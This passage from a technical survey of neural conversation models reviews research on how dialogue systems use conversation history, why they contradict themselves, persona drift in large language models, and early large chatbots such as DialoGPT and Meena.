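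In one shopping conversation, a customer asks for the Chinese-style clothing and wants a silk coat, and the shop assistant points out some handmade ones. The LSTM with attention replied "How much is it?" It gave the same reply after the words in every turn were scrambled, so that the assistant's opening line became "I afternoon help you Good?! Can".

Sankar and colleagues suggest that the recurrent models may follow a conversation better than the Transformer, because they are more sensitive to the order of turns. Part of this sensitivity may just be reliance on the last turn, which shuffling or reversing usually changes. On DailyDialog, dropping the last turn hurt the plain LSTM more than shuffling or reversing did. But on Persona Chat, reversing the turns raised its perplexity by 13.11 and dropping the last turn raised it by only 6.10, so the order of the other turns must have mattered there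 too.

The models depended on the history in some tasks. On bAbI, shuffling the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to about 45, though the Transformer's rose by only 0.38. On MutualFriends, keeping only the last turn raised perplexity by 32.13 for the LSTM with attention and by 20.11 for the Transformer, both from about 10.6. The plain LSTM's rose by only 1.44 from a worse starting point of 14.17, so it had probably never learned to use the earlier turns.

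These results have several limits. The researchers made the Transformer small because a full-sized one overfitted all four datasets, and they did not test help-desk chats, subtitles or film scripts. They measured only perplexity, and a small rise in it could mean either that the model doesn't use the history or that the reply can be predicted without it. For example, even a person who saw only the previous turn could easily predict "Thank you".

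### Rewarding replies that need the history

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, turned this test into a training method called inverse adversarial training. For each reply, the program compares its probability after the real history with its probability after a damaged copy:

reward = log p(reply | real history) − log p(reply | damaged history)

Suppose a specific reply has a probability of 0.01 after the real history and 0.0001 after the damaged one. Its reward is log 100, or 4.6. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 in both cases, its reward is 0. Training raises the probability of high-reward replies. When a reply's two probabilities are too close, training also lowers its probability after the damaged history. The rule resembles MMI, but it compares the real history with a damaged one instead of with no message, and it changes the model itself, not only the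 choice of reply.

In Sankar and colleagues' test, damaging the history raised the perplexity of a Transformer trained on DailyDialog by 2.71 before this training and by 3.69 after it. For an LSTM trained on subtitles, the increase grew from 1.94 to 2.37. The test is close to what the method trains for, so some gain was to be expected. The DailyDialog result also varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.65.

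The human ratings are more independent evidence. Twenty graduate students talked with each DailyDialog model and rated it from 1 to 5. With the method, the average rating for consistency with the history rose from 2.69 to 3.05, and the average for diversity rose from 3.05 to 3.34. When the training damaged only words and not whole turns, consistency was 2.71, about the same as without the method.

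A reply can also draw on the history but not fit the last message. In one example, a speaker asks how long the drive to London will take, then remarks that the listener hasn't seen his company car. The ordinary model replied that it didn't know what he was talking about. The MMI version that re-ranks replies repeated the remark almost word for word. The new model replied "No, I don't think we can arrive on time", which fits the question about the drive but not the remark about the car.

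### Adding facts from outside

A model may also lack the information that a good reply needs. When a Twitter user wrote that they were going to the restaurant Kusakabe, a neural model replied "Have a great time!", while a person recommended what to order. Few training conversations mention any one restaurant, so a model can't learn much about it from them.

Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, supplied the missing information from 1.1 million customer tips on the website Foursquare. Their program finds the business named in the message, looks up its tips, and keeps the ten most similar to the message. A second encoder gives each tip a weight pᵢ according to how well it matches the message, and adds the weighted tips to the encoder's final state u:

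decoder's starting state = u + Σ pᵢ × (vector for tip i)

The model learned general conversation from 23 million Twitter exchanges, and it learned to use tips by training on another million exchanges that name a business. Its BLEU score was 1.08, compared with 0.55 for an encoder-decoder trained only on the general exchanges. A model trained on the extra exchanges without the tips scored 0.80, so about half of the gain came from the extra conversations.

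Seven judges then compared the two models' replies in 500 conversations, dividing one point between each pair of replies. The model with tips averaged 0.521 for informativeness, a small but statistically significant lead. It averaged 0.505 for appropriateness, a lead that could easily be chance. Another version, trained to reproduce the tips, was also rated more informative than the ordinary model but clearly less appropriate.

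Some errors came from the tips. One reply praised a restaurant's food and its "lackluster" service in the same sentence, because the program had combined tips that disagreed. The conversations with tips had only two turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts help a model follow a longer conversation.

### Large language models over many turns

Today's large language models can attend to every word of a long conversation, but they often do worse when a user spreads a task over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 600 tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They cut each task into pieces and gave it to 15 models as the original instruction, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and as one piece per message from a simulated user. They ran each combination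 ten times, simulating over 200,000 conversations in total.

In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He needs five hours, because 8 melt each hour and he gains only 12. When the task is split across several messages, the one about melting can come last. Until then the answer seems to be three hours, and a model that has already given that answer may not revise it.

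When the models received the pieces of each task together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so splitting the tasks had lost little information. When they received the pieces one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average. Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that scores fell even though the models had several attempts in this setting and only the best counted.

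The models could often still do the tasks, but not dependably. Scores in the best runs fell by only about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then built on their wrong answers. They also gave the first and last messages too much weight compared with those in between. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in the two models tested for this. Removing most of the randomness from word choice didn't fix it.

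Newer models do somewhat better. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python code. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same kind of task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so doing well on a single message doesn't guarantee doing well in a conversation.

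Giving a model documents to draw on raises its scores, but they still drop when a question is spread over several messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten models had to combine several facts to answer a question. Without documents, the quality of the answers fell by 17% when the question came in pieces. With documents, it fell by 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one. Sometimes the search failed because the user's conversational wording contained too little information. In other cases, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them.

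*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in how models answer clinical questions. Presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once lowered accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average across 17 models. Some models that first declined to answer later accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate.

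Success rates over whole conversations can also exaggerate how often an agent loses track of what was said before. In *ToolTurns*, where each conversation contains an initial request and two follow-ups, the best agent completed 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. An agent with a 69.6% chance of completing each of three independent requests would complete all three only 34% of the time, so this gap alone doesn't show that the agent lost track. Better evidence that agents lose track is that every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request.

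### Too much weight on the model's own replies

In the 2019 tests, models often used too little of the conversation. Today's language models more often give too much weight to their own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues studied real conversations between users and chatbots in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code without that reply.

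A language-model judge found such problems in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%). For the three most common types, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found the problem in any of the 96 cases, so the content of the earlier replies seems to have caused the problems, rather than the length of the conversation. However, the researchers repeated only cases that had gone wrong, so some of the problems would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

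Li, Li and colleagues tested this by replaying conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited history gave clearly better final answers than the original. Across all five models, the average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 points. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit fixed 303 of 595 failures but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successes. It helped most with software commands and made results worse on coding tasks, perhaps because a later version of a program often builds on an earlier one.

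They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. The effect hardly depended on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation, unlike in the LSTM tests, where the last turn mattered most.

In longer conversations, an early mistake can make all the later replies wrong, and those replies can be so consistent with the mistake that nothing in them looks out of place. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on 100-turn conversations in which it had to keep track of a changing situation and every turn had an exact answer. With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with a checked summary of the current situation, accuracy did not collapse.

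In the ordinary conversations Huang and colleagues studied, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary also often gave better answers than keeping it in full. Even the last exchange alone was often enough, partly because 36% of the users' later messages needed no earlier context. Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn helped less in Laban and colleagues' test, raising GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 65.3. That was still far below the 93.0 it scored when it got the whole instruction at once.

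Researchers disagree about whether the model is at fault. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model can do the task but misreads what the user wants. They add a separate program that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction, and report that this recovers much of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead train the model on tasks given in pieces, using its own answers to the complete instructions as examples. Models with 3 to 14 billion weights then reached 92–100% of their scores on tasks given in a single message, so training can remove most of the gap, at least in models of that size.

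## Why do the models contradict themselves?

Vinyals and Le asked their subtitle model "what is your job?" and it answered "i'm a lawyer". They then asked "what do you do?" and it answered "i'm a doctor". Each answer is fine alone, so a test of single questions, like their comparison with CleverBot, can't reveal the contradiction. They had expected inconsistent answers from such a simple model and dataset.

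*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) gives a longer list of contradictions from a four-layer LSTM encoder-decoder trained on 25 million Twitter exchanges.

| Topic | First question and answer | Second question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Home | "Where do you live now?" Los Angeles | "In which city do you live now?" Madrid |
| Age | "How old are you?" 16 | "What's your age?" 18 |
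| Studies | "What is your major?" Psychology | "What did you study in college?" English literature |

### One model, thousands of speakers

The training text mixes lines from many thousands of people. Some film characters are lawyers and some are doctors, and the subtitles don't include the speakers' names. The model therefore learns how often each answer follows "what is your job?" across all films.

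Even a model that predicted film dialogue perfectly would contradict itself, because a question alone doesn't reveal who is answering. Suppose that after "what is your job?" the model gives "i'm a lawyer" a probability of 3.1% and "i'm a doctor" 3.0%, and that after "what do you do?" it gives them 2.9% and 3.2%. The most likely reply switches from lawyer to doctor, although the probabilities have hardly changed. Sampling makes contradictions more common. If fifty professions are equally likely, two sampled answers match only one time in fifty.

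Training does not correct contradictions such as giving different answers to two questions about the speaker's job. The loss measures the error on one recorded reply at a time, and each subtitle pair contains only one line and the next. No pair contains both questions, so the loss is the same whether or not the two answers agree. Longer training conversations help only if a speaker returns to a subject and the model uses the earlier turn. Encoder-decoders were poor at using earlier turns.

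Li and colleagues describe the most likely reply as a consensus of all the people in the training data. This consensus can be consistent on some subjects. In their example, almost any speaker can safely answer "Are you pregnant?" with "I'm not pregnant", while "I'm pregnant" fits only a speaker who also says that she is a woman.

### A vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues tried to give the model a persona, meaning the stable facts and manner that a speaker keeps through a conversation. They assigned every speaker in the training data a vector, which starts out random. The encoder reads the message as usual. At each word of the reply, an ordinary LSTM decoder calculates its gates and new content from the previous state and the latest word. The new model, which they call the Speaker Model, adds the vector of the person replying:

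gates and new content = squash( W × [previous state, latest word, v(speaker)] )

W is a matrix of learned weights, and "squash" keeps each result within a fixed range. Backpropagation adjusts the speaker vectors along with all the other weights, but a speaker's vector changes only when the program trains on that speaker's replies. To imitate a user, the program looks up that user's vector and supplies it at every word.

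Speakers who write similar replies end up with similar vectors, even though nobody labels the vectors with an age or a country. The model can therefore fill gaps in the data about one person using replies from similar speakers. For example, if two users both sound British and one has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for the other, even if nobody ever asked her.

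People also speak differently to different listeners. In the television comedy *Friends*, Ross talks one way to his sister Monica and another to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. A second version, the Speaker-Addressee Model, therefore combines the vectors of speaker i and listener j:

V(i, j) = tanh( W₁ × v(i) + W₂ × v(j) )

The decoder receives V(i, j), which represents the speaker and the addressee together, at every word instead of v(i), which represents only the speaker. This works even if the two people never talked to each other in the training data, as long as similar people did.

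Li and colleagues trained the Speaker Model on 24.7 million three-turn Twitter exchanges from 74,003 users who replied often during the first half of 2012. For the version that also models the listener, they used scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. That is too little data to learn conversation from, so they trained the network first on film subtitles and then on the scripts. In some tests they also re-ranked the replies by maximum mutual information (MMI).

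| Test | Ordinary network | Speaker vector | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92 | 1.12 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU with MMI | 1.41 | 1.66 | – |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Television, BLEU with MMI | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

On Twitter, the speaker vector lowered the loss by about 0.16 bits per token. Adding information about the listener made almost no further difference, perhaps because there were too few scripts to show how each pair of characters talks. It did have some effect on the printed replies. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", the model usually included her name in its answer.

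Neither measure tests consistency, so Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. They put the questions to the Speaker Model, using the vectors of 20 randomly chosen users, and to the ordinary network with MMI. Five judges compared the two systems' pairs of answers in each of the 480 cases. Excluding ties, they judged the Speaker Model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The Speaker Model won clearly in 6.1% of cases and the ordinary network in 1.6%.

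Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is small. In one of their examples, the model answers as a user from England who lives in London and studied business, and its answers are consistent. In another, the user lives in Jakarta, comes from England, and gives two different ages and two different subjects of study. The speaker vector changes which answers are likely, but the model still answers each question separately, without comparing the new answer with earlier ones.

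A single character rarely has enough lines to train a network. In *Making deep learning more human*, Rane trained an encoder-decoder on the Cornell film scripts and then on 896 exchanges between the butler Jeeves and his employer, using only Jeeves's side. The model picked up the butler's formality and a little of his wit, but its answers were short and usually dull. Rane argues that a model that keeps to short, safe lines makes fewer nonsensical remarks but loses most of the character. A second model, with a kind personality, was livelier but less reliable. For example, it answered "I try my best not to be" when asked whether it was coherent.

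### Profiles in plain sentences

A learned vector can't be read or edited. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) instead used a short written profile as the persona. Online workers wrote 1,155 profiles, each with at least five sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers, paired at random, each received a profile and had to get to know their partner while playing that character. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations and 162,064 turns.

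Since workers tend to repeat a profile's words, another group rewrote every profile with different wording. For example, "I love the beach" became "To me, there is nothing like a day at the seashore". Researchers could then check whether a model uses a profile's meaning or only its words.

Zhang and colleagues gave an encoder-decoder the profile in two ways. Putting it before the conversation raised perplexity from 38.1 to 40.5. Letting the decoder attend to the profile sentences lowered perplexity to 34.5 with the original profiles, but with the rewritten ones it was 38.2, no better than with no profile. A retrieval model that had to pick the true reply from 20 candidates showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 51% with the original profiles and stayed at 35% with the rewritten ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from words that the profile and the conversation shared.

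Workers then held 100 conversations with each model and rated how consistent the other speaker's persona was from 1 to 5. They also chose which of two profiles the other speaker had.

| Speaker | Consistency | Workers chose the right profile |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.36 | 95% |
| Encoder-decoder without a profile | 2.98 | 51% |
| Generative model with attention to its profile | 3.14 | 72% |
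| Retrieval model without a profile | 3.36 | 59% |
| Retrieval model with a profile | 3.44 | 81% |
| Language model trained on Twitter | 1.95 | 57% |
| Language model trained on film subtitles | 2.15 | 35% |

The profile made the characters easier to recognise, but its effect on consistency is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 conversations. Training data mattered more. Models trained on Persona-Chat scored about a point higher than those trained on films or Twitter, with or without a profile. Part of that gap may reflect general quality, since workers were unlikely to rate a nonsensical speaker as consistent.

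The models still contradicted themselves in the chats. The encoder-decoder without a profile wrote that it was allergic to pets, then that it had a cat, then that it had no animals. A retrieval model whose profile included "I have two cats" opened with "I do not have pets."

### A classifier that spots contradictions

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treats self-contradiction as a problem of natural language inference, a task other researchers had already studied. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

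To create examples, workers reduced each Persona-Chat profile sentence to a three-part fact, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program attached the same facts to chat lines that expressed them, then generated contradictions by changing one part: the relation (liking cooking becomes disliking it), the thing (short becomes tall) or a number (three sisters become four). This produced about 310,000 training pairs. The best classifier was right on 92% of a test set that people had checked, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label.

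Welleck and colleagues used the classifier to re-rank the candidate replies of a retrieval model:

new score = old score − λ × (s₁ − s₁₀) × c

s₁ and s₁₀ are the scores of the first and tenth candidates, and c is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts the profile. If λ and c are both 1, the top reply drops to tenth place. In one example, the profile included "i love country music", but the model's first choice was "yes. i do not like country though." After re-ranking, it was "i really like country", followed by a question about pets.

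Re-ranking the candidate replies reduced contradictions in a test where a third of the candidates contradicted the speaker's profile. The share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the profile fell from 32.5% to 9.0% for facts about what the speaker has, and from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes. The improvement was smaller in live conversations, with 100 per system. Workers marked 23% of the original model's replies as contradictory, compared with 19% of the re-ranked ones. Adjusting for how strict or lenient each worker was changed these figures to 25% and 16%, with margins of error nearly as wide as the gap.

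The filter checks replies only against the profile. If the profile doesn't mention siblings, the filter won't catch a model that invents a sister in Rome and later says it is an only child. The filter also checks only pairs of sentences, so it can miss a contradiction that takes three to show, such as "I never eat meat on Tuesdays," "Today is Tuesday" and "I had steak for lunch."

Re-ranking does not change the dialogue model. *Will I Sound Like Me?* reports that three later profile-based models, tested on the same kind of candidate list, were still highly insensitive to contradictory words, even when given the profile.

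### Making contradictions unlikely

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, trained the model to give contradictory replies lower probability. They applied unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues had used to penalise repeated words, to whole replies. If Dialogue NLI marks a reply as contradicting the sentence before it, the training penalises every word of that reply. Replies that don't contradict it get the ordinary loss.

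Their starting point was a Transformer encoder-decoder that had trained on 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on Persona-Chat. Its perplexity of 11.4 matched the best systems of the time. But it found contradictory replies easier to predict than unrelated ones:

| Reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first sentence | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Neither follows nor contradicts | 36.7 | 39.4 |
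| Contradicts the first sentence | 12.5 | 248.9 |

A contradiction usually repeats most of the words in the sentence it contradicts, and the model had learned that repeated words are likely. After a speaker wrote that they did not like running, the ordinary model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it slightly favoured the contradiction. After the new training, the perplexity was 226.9 for "I love running" and 9.4 for "I despise running".

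The model chose an unrelated reply over a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. When it was given full conversations instead of single sentences, the share rose from 37% to 70%, so it still chose the contradiction in three cases out of ten. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

These tests measure how the model scores replies that somebody else wrote. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) object that the study never counted contradictions in the model's own replies. They also point out that Dialogue NLI covers only the personal facts found in Persona-Chat, and that a program generated many of its labels.

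### Contradictions that people wrote

Nie and colleagues built a broader dataset, DECODE, in which the contradictions need not concern a profile. Workers read part of an existing conversation and continued it so that the last turn contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They wrote 17,713 such conversations, and three other workers confirmed 4,121 of them. In one conversation, a speaker sympathises about an embarrassing ash stain on somebody's trousers and later says such stains are no big deal.

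Two kinds of classifier were trained on this data. One reads the whole conversation as a single text, and the other compares the last turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker and takes the highest contradiction score. The whole-conversation classifier was more accurate on the workers' conversations (97% against 93%), but the pairwise classifier was more accurate on chats between people and bots (85% against 70%).

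In a further test, Nie and colleagues deleted the turns that the last line contradicted, so that no contradiction was left. The whole-conversation classifier recognised this in only 34% of cases, against 78% for the pairwise one. The whole-conversation classifier had apparently learned what the workers' contradictory lines tend to look like, without checking them against the earlier turns. The pairwise method never reads the other speaker's turns, so it cannot interpret a bot's "Yes" when the other speaker has asked whether it has a dog.

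Real contradictions are also rare, which makes them hard to catch. In 764 chats with bots, people marked 381 of 8,933 turns as contradictory. The best classifier found 74% of them, but only 24% of the turns it flagged were contradictory, so it raised roughly 900 false alarms.

Nie and colleagues used this classifier to choose among candidate replies from BlenderBot, a large Facebook chatbot. They took half of the test conversations from places where the bot had contradicted itself, so the contradiction rates below are far higher than in ordinary use.

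| How the program chose the reply | Contradictions, by the classifier | Contradictions, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Same sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Re-ranking helped, but people still judged a quarter of the replies contradictory in the best case. The classifier's figure of 1.1% mostly shows that re-ranking can find replies the classifier labels as consistent. Beam search improved less by the classifier's measure because its candidates are so alike that when one contradicts the conversation, the rest usually do too.

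### Persona drift in large language models

A large language model usually receives its persona as written instructions at the start of a conversation, much like a Persona-Chat profile, and can attend to them throughout. Its behaviour still moves away from the persona as the conversation grows, which researchers call persona drift.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

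The models drifted out of character as the conversations went on, and drifted faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Their answers and measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. At the start, certain words distinguished the two, such as "Magnificent" for the character Gaston and "As an AI" for the plain model. By the last round, the number of such distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. All the models drifted, though larger ones drifted less. The conversations fitted easily within every model's memory limit, so the instructions were still part of the input.

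The 2015 subtitle model had no character of its own and answered as a different person each time, while newer models that are given a role return to one default character. Sometimes that is an improvement. When Gemma 3 played Lestat, it answered a question about how to hurt someone at the start of a conversation and refused the same question after 102 rounds. But a model told to tutor only by asking questions may end up giving the answers.

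Drift can begin much earlier. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 result in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed cause, that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to. Another proposed cause is that training rewards replies that please the user, which may pull models away from an awkward character.

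A model's default character can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in a model's internal state that separates assistant-like behaviour from other roles. It uses 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each subject. Three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or the AI's own self-awareness.

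### Asking the same question twice

A model can drift from its character's manner without contradicting itself. *SPASM* (2026) measures something closer to the lawyer-and-doctor fault. Before every turn, it asks the model fixed questions about its persona in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions don't affect the real one. A program then measures how far the answers have moved from the first ones. It compares vectors that represent the meaning of each answer, so it could miss a small but direct contradiction, such as answering 16 and later 18.

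*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on a declassified CIA report on police interrogation. Its program gives a model that plays a real-world person ten questions about age, family and work, then 40 follow-up questions that build on the answers, and finally the first ten again. A model playing a computer science professor, for example, has to name the exact course it taught last semester. Such questions quickly go beyond the profile, where the Dialogue NLI filter could not detect contradictions.

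Kim and colleagues scored three things: whether the answers agree with one another, whether they agree with facts found on the web, and whether repeated questions get the same answers. The first score also penalises evasion. An agent that never contradicts itself but dodges half the questions gets 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. They tested ten personas from each of eight systems, along with 63 real people who answered as themselves. No system matched the people's combined score, even though earlier tests had rated some of them as highly consistent.

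The three best systems relied on written instructions or on looking up stored facts. The two worst were existing models that their developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to play personas. One of them came from *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and had been trained specifically for consistency. These results don't settle whether instructions work better than training, because all five systems that used instructions or stored facts ran on the same recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the two fine-tuned ones did not.

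Other evidence favours training. *Point of Order* (2025) simulates speakers in civic meetings and measures how accurately a classifier identifies the speaker early and late in a simulation. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models given only instructions and 0.080 for models also trained on such meetings. It changed less for the trained models in 12 of 18 comparisons. If training made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen in at least 12 comparisons about 12% of the time.

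Detecting contradictions automatically is still hard for many models. *VISTA* (2025) tests this on 250 conversations in which a model contradicts its own earlier turn and 250 in which it doesn't. When the checking program looked at individual claims without the full conversation, one model scored 1.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed contradictions and false alarms. Adding the full conversation raised scores sharply, by 61 points in one case, mainly because the models then found contradictions they had missed. In Nie and colleagues' earlier tests on chats with bots, however, the classifier that read the whole conversation was the weaker one.

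## Did larger models and more data remove the failures?

Larger models and more data made the failures less common but did not remove them. In 2019 and 2020, teams at HuggingFace, Microsoft, Google and Facebook built dialogue models, the largest with 9.4 billion weights. Their replies made sense far more often than those of earlier chatbots, but the models still repeated stock phrases, contradicted themselves and invented facts. Much of the progress came from the kind of training data and from how the models chose replies. The training objective changed more after 2020, when developers began to train models on human ratings.

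### Books first, then conversation

Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, list three faults of earlier neural chatbots: an inconsistent personality, little use of anything before the last turn, and generic replies. They thought a model should train on general text before dialogue. They started with a 12-layer Transformer that OpenAI had trained on over 7,000 unpublished books, about 800 million words. Unlike pairs of subtitles, novels let a model learn from long passages. They then trained it for about ten hours on Persona-Chat, a dataset of small talk between workers playing assigned characters.

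This second stage had two objectives. The model had to predict the recorded words, as usual, and also to pick the true next line from a few random ones:

loss = 2 × (loss on the words) + (loss on picking the next line)

A competition server scored the systems on conversations that the competitors had not seen. The last column measures how many content words a reply shares with the recorded one.

| System | Perplexity | Picked the true reply out of 20 | Shared words (F1) |
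|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 29.8 | 12.6% | 16.2 |
| Retrieval model with a profile | – | 55.2% | 11.9 |
| TransferTransfo | 16.3 | 80.7% | 19.5 |

The model had trained directly on picking the next line, which probably explains part of its lead on that task. Wolf and colleagues also think the perplexity is low partly because many conversations open with the same greetings and repeat phrases from the profiles. The comparison changes the architecture, the pretraining and the objective at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

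### DialoGPT and Reddit

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained Microsoft's DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit exchanges, totaling 1.8 billion words. They removed very bland replies, about 1% of the data. The model is a Transformer without a separate encoder and comes in versions with 117, 345 and 762 million weights.

For 2,000 messages, three judges each compared two replies and chose the one that a person was more likely to have written. The 345-million version was one side of every comparison:

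| Compared with | DialoGPT (345 million) preferred | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's earlier encoder-decoder, trained on Twitter | 76% | 20% |
| The 762-million version | 47% | 47% |
| The same model with beam search | 54% | 40% |
| The same model with MMI re-ranking | 41% | 54% |
| A human reply | 45% | 50% |

Doubling the number of weights did not affect the judges' preferences, but changing how the program chose a reply did. Beam search also raised BLEU-2 from 17.0% to 21.8%, above the 17.9% for human replies, although the judges liked its replies less.

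With MMI re-ranking, the model beat the human replies, 50% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because many real Reddit replies are erratic or refer to jokes that the judges didn't know. They also tried training the model on the MMI reward, which is high when a reply makes the message easy to guess. The model learned to repeat the message, much as Ritter and colleagues' translation program had.

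The judges saw only single replies. When Google researchers had people hold longer conversations with DialoGPT, only 57% of its replies made sense. Microsoft had not released a program for choosing the model's replies, so the researchers wrote their own, which may have lowered the result.

### Meena: sensible and specific

Google's Meena, like Vinyals and Le's models, was an encoder-decoder trained on conversation, but it used Transformer layers instead of LSTMs. It had 2.6 billion weights, with one block of layers in the encoder and 13 in the decoder. Google trained it on 40 billion words from public social media for 30 days, using 2,048 processor cores.

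*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* also introduced a new human score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Workers first decide whether a reply makes sense in its context. If it does, they decide whether it is specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other messages. A reply that mentions Roger Federer counts as specific. The score is

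SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % that are specific) / 2

To show why SSA averages sensibleness and specificity, the researchers wrote a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. None of the bot's replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

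In the main test, people chatted freely for 14 to 28 turns:

| Speaker | Makes sense | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena with better reply selection | – | – | 79% |
| Meena as first trained | – | – | 72% |
| CleverBot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |

CleverBot scored only 44% on the fixed prompts, which supports the suspicion that Vinyals and Le's list of unrelated questions put it at a disadvantage. In free conversation it could steer towards familiar topics, and many of the turns were greetings and goodbyes.

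Across different versions of Meena, lower perplexity went with higher SSA. The relation was nearly linear, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score. The relation was probably this close because the versions shared the same training data, vocabulary and way of choosing replies. When those are fixed, perplexity mostly measures how well a model has learned. This may also be why the result seems to contradict Serban and colleagues, whose newer models had higher perplexity and better human ratings.

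Meena's scores improved through changes to how it chose replies, which left the trained network and its perplexity unchanged. Drawing 20 random replies and keeping the most probable scored about 10 points higher than drawing a single reply. Choosing each token from only the 40 most likely raised SSA from 72% to 74%. A rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn accounted for most of the remaining rise to 79%.

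The rule was needed because about a third of conversations with the unfiltered Meena became repetitive towards the end. In one, a user who doubted its travel wishes asked "are you lying to me?" Meena replied that it would love to go to Japan too, then gave nearly the same reply three more times.

### BlenderBot: better examples and longer replies

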